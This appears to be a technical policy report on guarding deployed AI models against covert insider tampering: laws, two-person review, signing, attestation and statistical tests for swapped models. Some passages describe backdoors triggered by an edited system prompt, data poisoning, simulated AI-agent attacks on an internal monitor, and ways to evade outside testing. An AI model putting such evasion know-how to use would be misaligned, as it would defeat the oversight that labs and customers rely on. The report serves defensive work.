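California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring protection against covert changes by insiders. It took effect in January 2026, and most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with the most computing power. According to the passage METR quotes, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Part of the framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

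The law therefore names both the act and the insider, but it lets the company choose its controls. A developer that promises two-person approval has to keep that promise, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but a vaguer promise requires less. The provision also covers only weights. It doesn't cover edits to a system prompt or a routing rule, and it is debatable whether it covers poisoning the data for a future model.

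SB 53's reporting rules are even narrower. Developers must report an unauthorized change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A hidden bias toward one company's products would be very unlikely to qualify.

These legal duties are separate from some of the best-known company policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, whose current version took effect on July 8, is voluntary, and the company covers its SB 53 obligations in other documents.

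The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity. The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its signatories agree to more specific measures. METR (2025) notes that signatories need a framework with a high-level description of how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and takes this to include their security measures. Under the code's security commitment, signatories must say which attackers they are defending against, including insiders, but the commitment mainly covers theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. A signatory could reasonably decide that protecting against insiders calls for two-person approval of changes, although the code doesn't directly require it.

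RAND's guidance has no legal force. *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that altered weights can lead to worse performance or targeted attacks, and recommends encryption, access controls and version monitoring. A fuller RAND table lists 19 controls for the weights of deployed models, with model theft as a threat for 16 of them. Two controls directly address unauthorized changes by recommending regular integrity checks, hashes and digital signatures. None of the 19 requires a second person's approval, so a lab could implement them all and one authorized engineer could still replace a model if they also updated the recorded hash.

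Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards agency NIST to write voluntary guidance on integrity covering all of a model's development. They also propose that teams from the US intelligence community attack labs' infrastructure to test it. Such tests would be especially useful for approval systems, because nobody can tell from a written policy whether an engineer knows a way around it.

### How much a second reviewer adds

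Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of bad changes. If they judge independently, 9% of bad changes (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved, 30% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

Real reviewers usually fall somewhere in between. If m is the share of bad changes that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

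m² + ρm(1 − m)

When m is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, the result is 19.5%. The second reviewer therefore cuts failures by about a third, rather than by the 70% that simple multiplication gives.

Two reviewers can miss the same bad changes even if they never talk to each other. Suppose 70% of bad changes are obvious to any engineer and the other 30% are too subtle for any engineer to notice. Then 30% will get through no matter how carefully both reviewers read. An insider will try to make a subtle change, so review would probably catch less than 70% of sabotage. A second reviewer who has different expertise, or who runs the change instead of reading it, is likely to add more than another member of the author's team.

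If reviewers treat a rejected bad change as an honest mistake, the insider can revise it and try again. If each attempt has a 9% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of at least one success. A lab can prevent this by keeping rejected changes and having someone look for patterns in them. This takes little time because most authors won't have many suspicious rejections.

Approval protects only the ways into production that require it. Suppose a lab has five ways to change a model's behavior. Four have reviews that let through 9% of bad changes, and the fifth has no review. If accidental mistakes are spread evenly among the five, the lab will catch about 73% of them and may think its controls are working fairly well. An insider who knows about the fifth way will use it and succeed every time, even if the lab adds a third reviewer to the other four.

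Anthropic makes the same general point in its roadmap, where it describes security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link". The company has had at least one gap like this in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on contractor traffic that the filters didn't cover. This was an oversight, not tampering, but it shows how a control can work properly and still miss a large volume of traffic. The remedy is to list every path into production and have the servers refuse anything that arrives another way. That can take months of engineering, but it needn't slow down each change afterwards.

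### Collusion, emergencies and executives

Two-person approval fails if both people are in on the plan. The simplest defense is to stop people from choosing who reviews their changes. An insider with one accomplice among 20 eligible reviewers is certain to get approval if they can choose the reviewer. Random selection cuts the chance to 5% per attempt, and an honest colleague sees the change each time an attempt fails.

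But random reviewers know less about the code, so they are slower and may miss more. Google's rule that a system's owners must approve changes to it favors expertise over independence. A lab could require one approver who knows the system and another whom the software picks from a different team. This would probably delay most changes by a few hours to a day, so it makes sense only for files that directly affect behavior, such as graders, system prompts and routing rules.

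Emergencies need a faster procedure. When a model starts behaving badly at night, the person on call may have to change the prompt before anyone can review it. BAB allows this if the engineer sets an emergency flag and writes a justification. The system then saves a copy of the code and notifies both the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. Notifying the security team is important because the insider may belong to the team that owns the service.

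This procedure causes almost no delay, but it detects a bad change only after the change has gone live. A lab could limit the damage by having emergency changes expire unless a second person approves them within an hour, which would require someone to be on call. Even then, a service that gave ten million replies a day would send more than 400,000 in that hour. The time limit also doesn't protect against a change to training data, because a training run may start within the hour. But there are few good reasons to make emergency changes to training data, so a lab could disallow them.

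Executives are harder to control because they can change the rules or tell two employees to approve something. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers across the industry prevent even malicious insiders with the highest level of access from gaining much ability to cause a catastrophe. It specifically mentions unauthorized modification of models. Developers would probably need controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO".

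Anthropic commits to meeting this standard only under certain conditions, including confidence that its relevant competitors are doing the same. On its own, it plans to monitor insiders by using AI to search its records of development work. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will reach this level as soon as early 2027, so the gap between the recommendation and the commitment could matter soon.

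The best available remedy is to give someone outside the executive's control a role in a small number of decisions. For example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or an embedded outside evaluator could be required to approve any change to the approval rules and be notified automatically of every emergency override. Outside approval might take days, which is too slow for daily work but reasonable for rule changes that happen a few times a year. An executive could still try to remove the outsider, but that would be visible and much harder to explain than a quiet instruction to an engineer.

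### When AI writes most of the code

By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that entered Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Human review doesn't speed up to match. If a team makes 50 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, review takes 12.5 hours a day, which ten people can share fairly easily. If AI agents raise the number to 250, review takes 62.5 hours a day, which is full-time work for nearly eight people.

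Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. If one change in 100,000 is malicious, someone who reviews 20 a day will see one roughly every 20 years. Anthropic's February report found signs of this problem among employees who approve commands before Claude Code runs them. Their review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost everything they saw was harmless. Most users had also set Claude Code to approve code changes automatically. The review that code gets before it enters a shared codebase is a separate step, but the same pressures apply there.

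A lab could partly solve this problem by occasionally giving reviewers fake bad changes. Airport security already uses a similar method. Some X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a fake weapon to a bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch. If one change in 200 were a test, a reviewer would see one about every two weeks, and the extra work would take about 0.5% of their time. The lab would also learn whether its reviewers catch 70% of bad changes or far fewer.

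AI reviewers can handle far more code than people can. Anthropic's automated reviewer looks for common errors, security flaws and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. In February it could comment on a change but not block it. Letting it block changes would add a few minutes to each one, plus the time people spend on false alarms. If it wrongly blocked 5% of 1,000 daily changes, people would have to sort out 50 false alarms a day.

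Anthropic has published better figures for a related monitor, which watches what Claude Code does inside the company. In tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle, and 98 to 100% of two smaller sets. AI agents carried out these attacks, many in artificial settings, so the results don't show how well the monitor would catch a skilled engineer disguising a reward change. In real use, it raised around 10,000 alarms a week, which other AI models filtered and summarized. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, so human review was still limited and depended on what those models selected.

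A lab can reserve two-person review for the changes that matter most. These could include every edit to a grader, a system prompt or the setting that selects the live checkpoint, while AI reviewers handle most of the rest. This would delay the sensitive changes by a few hours and hardly affect the others. The risk is that a file outside the sensitive group, such as a shared software library, could easily affect the model's behavior too.

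Automatic tests can guard against some of that danger, whoever wrote the code. Anthropic tests whether new infrastructure code breaks certain security rules, such as a ban on two machines communicating. A lab could write a similar test to confirm that a server still refuses a prompt or checkpoint without two valid approvals. The test would run in seconds and work the same way however many changes were made that day, but no insider could be allowed to edit it without someone else's approval.

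## How can anyone tell that the deployed version is the approved one?

Approval protects users only if the servers run what the lab approved. The lab can check this by comparing files, but most outsiders can compare only the model's answers.

### Hashing and signing a release

A lab first needs a fixed record of what it approved. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format for such records, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

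A signing program runs every file in the release through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of a 750-gigabyte file changes about half of those 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the signature on a hash h is essentially

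s = h^d mod n

where d is the private key. Anyone who knows the public numbers e and n can check that s^e mod n equals h, but they can't produce a valid s without d.

Before a server loads the model, it hashes its own copy of each file, compares the results with the manifest and checks the manifest's signature. The signature covers the whole manifest, so replacing a single file makes the check fail. Reading 750 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes about six minutes, so a lab can run this check whenever a server starts.

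OpenSSF points out that one team generally trains a model and another deploys it. If the model's files are signed, the deploying team doesn't have to trust everyone who handled them in between. But a signature proves only that someone with the private key signed these exact files. If an insider poisoned the training data and nobody noticed, the lab will sign the poisoned model.

### What the signed record has to cover

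An OpenSSF manifest can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. A language model in production also depends on several other things, which the lab would have to add to the manifest.

| Part | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, including each compressed copy |
| Adapters and steering vectors | A hash of each, and the rule for when to apply it |
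| System prompt | The exact text, or the template and the code that fills it in |
| Conversation template | The markers for each speaker, and how much history to include |
| Routing and filters | The rules, the classifiers, and every model they can choose |
| Sampling | The temperature, the cutoff for unlikely tokens, and any adjustment to token scores |

The servers also have to refuse to load anything that isn't on the list. Otherwise, every listed file could pass the check while an unlisted adapter changed the answers. Some parts can change between requests, such as today's date in a system prompt or the server that a router picks. The lab can't sign these in advance, but it can sign the code that produces them and log what that code did.

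Leaving the system prompt out of the check would be particularly bad. Banerjee and Aarne note that someone could swap in a prompt containing the trigger for a backdoor. A small edit after approval could then activate a backdoor planted in the weights months earlier, and a check of the weights alone would show no change.

The system that converts the weights can sign a statement for each compressed copy, linking the original's hash to the copy's. OpenSSF also plans to add details such as training data sources and hardware to its format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is about tamper-proof records of this kind.

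### Who holds the key

If a release engineer keeps the private key on a laptop, that engineer can sign an altered model and every server will accept it. It is safer to keep the key inside dedicated hardware that signs only after two people approve. The staff who run the servers then need only the public key.

OpenSSF's format works with a company's own keys or with Sigstore, a signing service that can tie a signature to a person's or system's login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the verifier specifies which identity the signature must come from. A server could therefore accept signatures only from the lab's release system and reject a valid signature from an individual employee.

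An insider who can't sign might try to change the list of keys or identities the servers accept, so that list needs the same protection as the signing key. An executive may be able to order changes to both, unless the servers also require a signature from an outside body.

The check also requires trusting the program that performs it. An insider who controls a server's software can make the server report the approved hash while running a different model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking served models through a hardware-enforced channel.

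### Attestation and public logs

Attestation uses a chip to provide evidence of what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into a measurement. On request, the chip signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. The request normally includes a fresh random number, so nobody can replay an old answer.

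The best-documented example in a consumer AI service is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple built it mainly for privacy, but much of the design also makes covert changes harder.

Apple publishes the measurements of all the code that runs on these servers in an append-only log. Such logs usually combine the hashes of all their entries into one summary value. If someone deletes or rewrites an old entry, the summary no longer matches the copies that other people saved. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that a server's attested measurement matches a release in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.

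Apple's servers have no remote login or debugging tools, and staff can't load additional code onto them while they are running. Model files have the same protection against modification as the code. Apple also hides users' identities from the system that distributes requests, so an insider there can't easily send one person's messages to an altered machine.

An AI lab could use the same design to prove that a server runs a listed combination of code, weights and settings. The log needs to include only a hash of the weights, so the weights could stay secret. An insider who wanted to deploy a different model would have to add it to the public log first, which is a strong deterrent.

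Outsiders couldn't learn from the log what a change does, though. Researchers can examine Apple's software because Apple promises to publish each production image within 90 days of logging it. If a lab publishes only a hash of its weights, researchers will know only that the weights changed. Apple's promise to publish measurements refers to code, so its published description doesn't make clear how much outsiders can verify about the model files.

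Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, writes the operating system and decides which code to sign, though an outside observer monitors part of the hardware's preparation. A lab that rents or buys its chips would depend on the manufacturer instead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to physical leaks among the things that must not fail. It adds that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which some models run on.

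Apple's design also makes investigations harder, because the servers delete each request after answering it. This protects privacy, but the company can't rerun a request that produced a suspicious answer.

### Why identical models give different answers

A lab that records its deployed model's inputs and outputs can run the approved model on the same inputs and compare the results. The comparison isn't simple, because the same model often gives different answers to the same input, even with random sampling turned off.

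Part of the reason is that rounding makes the order of addition matter. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If the computer cancels the two large numbers first, the result is 0.1.

This variation comes mainly from changes in how many users' requests a server processes together, according to Thinking Machines, an AI company. The software may divide up a long sum differently for a small batch of requests than for a large one, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines found that a more common explanation, that the many parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models, because the same batch normally gives the same result every time.

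*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can also significantly alter a model's responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, because a tiny difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes much of this variation on fixed hardware, and a lab could then require an exact match. But most services use a mixture of chips and software, so a practical test has to measure how much unmodified copies of the model differ from each other and look for differences larger than that.

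### Rerunning answers inside the lab

*DiFR* describes a test of this sort. A common way to sample a token is to add random noise to each token's raw score and choose the highest total. If the lab records the seed, the number that generates the noise, it can reproduce the noise exactly. The verifier feeds the finished answer back into the approved model and calculates, at each position,

gap = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

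where c is the token that the server wrote and v is the one that the verifier would have chosen. For each token, ℓ is the raw score and g is the noise, while T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, as they did more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Rounding usually causes small gaps, so a run of large ones suggests that something else has changed.

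The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, deliberately altering the settings. They could recognize a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly from about 300 tokens, and subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the basic test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs used a mixture of chips, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server.

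Rerunning the model on a finished answer takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The researchers also tested compressed records of the model's internal activity, which revealed 4-bit compression of the model from just two tokens. But those records show only that the approved model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

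A lab looking for an insider would have to adapt the test. Suppose it reruns 1% of ten million daily replies, and a covert change affects 0.03% of traffic. About 30 of the 100,000 replies it checks will be altered. Averaging all the scores would hide those 30, so the lab has to check each reply separately. It also has to rebuild the input from the approved system prompt. If it reuses the prompt in the server's log and someone has edited that prompt, the approved model will reproduce the altered answer and the test will miss the change.

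The method requires the weights, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on closed ones like Claude or GPT. Anthropic's prototype for checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights serves the same purpose inside the company.

### Testing with nothing but queries

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of language model services, including 50 defenses. None of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider works without the provider's cooperation, so customers acting alone can only use statistical methods.

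Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two sets of answers. One set comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the service. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character or token. The test then calculates

distance = A + B − 2C

where A is the average similarity within the trusted set, B the average within the service's set, and C the average between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the sets, as Kröger and Barkett did, to see how large a distance chance alone can produce.

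In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt, and accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. It also detected a model fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so it can affect answers on other subjects.

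They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as a different model would have. Compression or different software could explain these differences, so they aren't evidence of insider tampering. Passing didn't prove that a model was unaltered, since Together AI passed every test although it had said it used compression. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

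Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For*, got much weaker results. For smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time and often did no better than chance. Differences in serving software could also cause false alarms. A positive result is therefore a good reason to ask a provider questions, but it is only weak evidence of wrongdoing.

The test is even weaker when only some requests go to the altered model. If that share is q, the formula implies that the expected distance shrinks to q² times its full value. When q is 10%, 1% of the distance is left, and when q is 0.03%, about a ten-millionth is left, which is far too small to detect.

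### Watching for changes over time

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to compare the service with its own past behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do this with services that reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of the probabilities. These fluctuate from request to request, so the test averages several readings for each token and compares the averages from two periods.

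In tests on altered open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Fine-tuning with adapters was much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning because it changed the weights far less.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open models. When they asked some of the companies about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The researchers mention insiders as one possible cause, but their test can't distinguish an insider's change from a software update.

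Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the necessary probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by searching for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely. If a small change to the model raises one token's score by d, its probability rises from 50% to

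1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With d at 0.1 and the temperature T at 1, that is only 52%. Lowering T to 0.1 raises it to 73%, which a tester can notice after relatively few requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the model's text.

Both methods are good at finding changes that affect the whole model, but a serving rule that applies only to questions about one politician would not change the response to "x". A provider could also evade such monitoring by treating the test requests differently from ordinary ones.

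### Proofs from the provider

Customers could get much stronger evidence with the provider's help, without seeing the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider publishes a hash that commits it to one model. The provider also sends a commitment to the model's raw scores with each answer. Customers can later demand proof for randomly chosen requests, and the commitments prevent the provider from changing its records afterward.

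Song's system also commits the provider to its hidden system prompt and sampling rule. The provider then produces a mathematical proof that its computation was consistent with those commitments. The proof covers a random sample of the calculations, and anyone can verify it on an ordinary computer. Producing a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU, so proving every answer from a leading model is still far from practical.

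The system is also designed mainly to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model. At its default settings, it can accept an answer in which nearly half the computation or nearly half the tokens break the rules. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song explicitly excludes cases where a provider does all the computation but then makes small changes to the output, which an insider with a political or commercial aim might want to do. The commitment to the system prompt is more useful here, since a changed prompt would no longer match it.

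### How many requests a tester needs

Suppose a covert change affects a share p of requests. The chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, a tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For a change that affects 1% of requests, that is about 300. At 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate of the share affected by Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, it is about 10,000.

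Ten thousand requests are affordable, but the tester also has to recognize an altered answer. A tester who recognizes one in ten needs about 100,000 requests. Some altered answers look exactly like ordinary mistakes, so the tester can only check whether such mistakes have become more common. Suppose 1% of the programs a model writes normally contain a certain flaw, and a covert change raises this to 1.03%. Even a tester who knew the normal rate precisely would need about 1.2 million requests to detect the increase reliably.

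The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real traffic. If a change applies only to one company's account, p is zero for every other account, and no number of requests from those accounts will reveal the change. A backdoor's trigger may also never appear in the test requests.

The lab has a large advantage here. Its logs contain the real requests, including those from the affected account. It can also compare the deployed files and settings with the approved ones, which doesn't require finding the changed behavior.

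| Who is checking | What they can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A user | That some answers seem different | Whether anything changed, and why |
| A business customer | That answers to a fixed set of tests changed, and roughly when | Who authorized the change, and what happens outside the tests |
| An outside auditor with access to the lab | Whether the servers, settings and logs they inspect match the approved record | Whether the lab showed them everything |
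| The lab | Whether all known production systems match the record | Whether an insider controls the record or the checks |

A customer's tests may also cover the wrong product, because results from the developer interface can stay perfectly steady while the company's app changes.

### Telling an unauthorized change from an update

Labs often change their systems for good reasons, such as fixing faults, adding safeguards and moving to new hardware. Suppose an outside test detects 50 authorized changes in a year and one unauthorized change made by an insider. The tester gets 51 alarms, and a randomly chosen one has only about a 2% chance of being the insider's.

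The lab could make these alarms much more useful by publishing a signed notice of every change, with the time and the parts affected. Publishing system prompts already discloses changes to one part of the deployed system. If the lab issued notices for 48 of the 50 changes, the tester would have only three unexplained alarms to investigate. The notices wouldn't need to reveal trade secrets, since "new serving software, 14:00" would be enough to match an alarm to a change.

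Labs update their models often, so there is rarely just one approved version. A new model may go to 5% of users first, while others stay on the old one and a few business customers keep an even older one. A server has to accept all of these versions, so an insider might be able to send users to an approved version that isn't meant for them.

Old versions also keep their valid signatures. After the lab fixes a dangerous fault, someone could undo the fix by putting back the earlier release, which would still pass a signature check. The signed record therefore has to state where each version may run and when its approval expires. The lab also needs a quick way to withdraw an approval early, and every server has to check for withdrawals before it loads a model.
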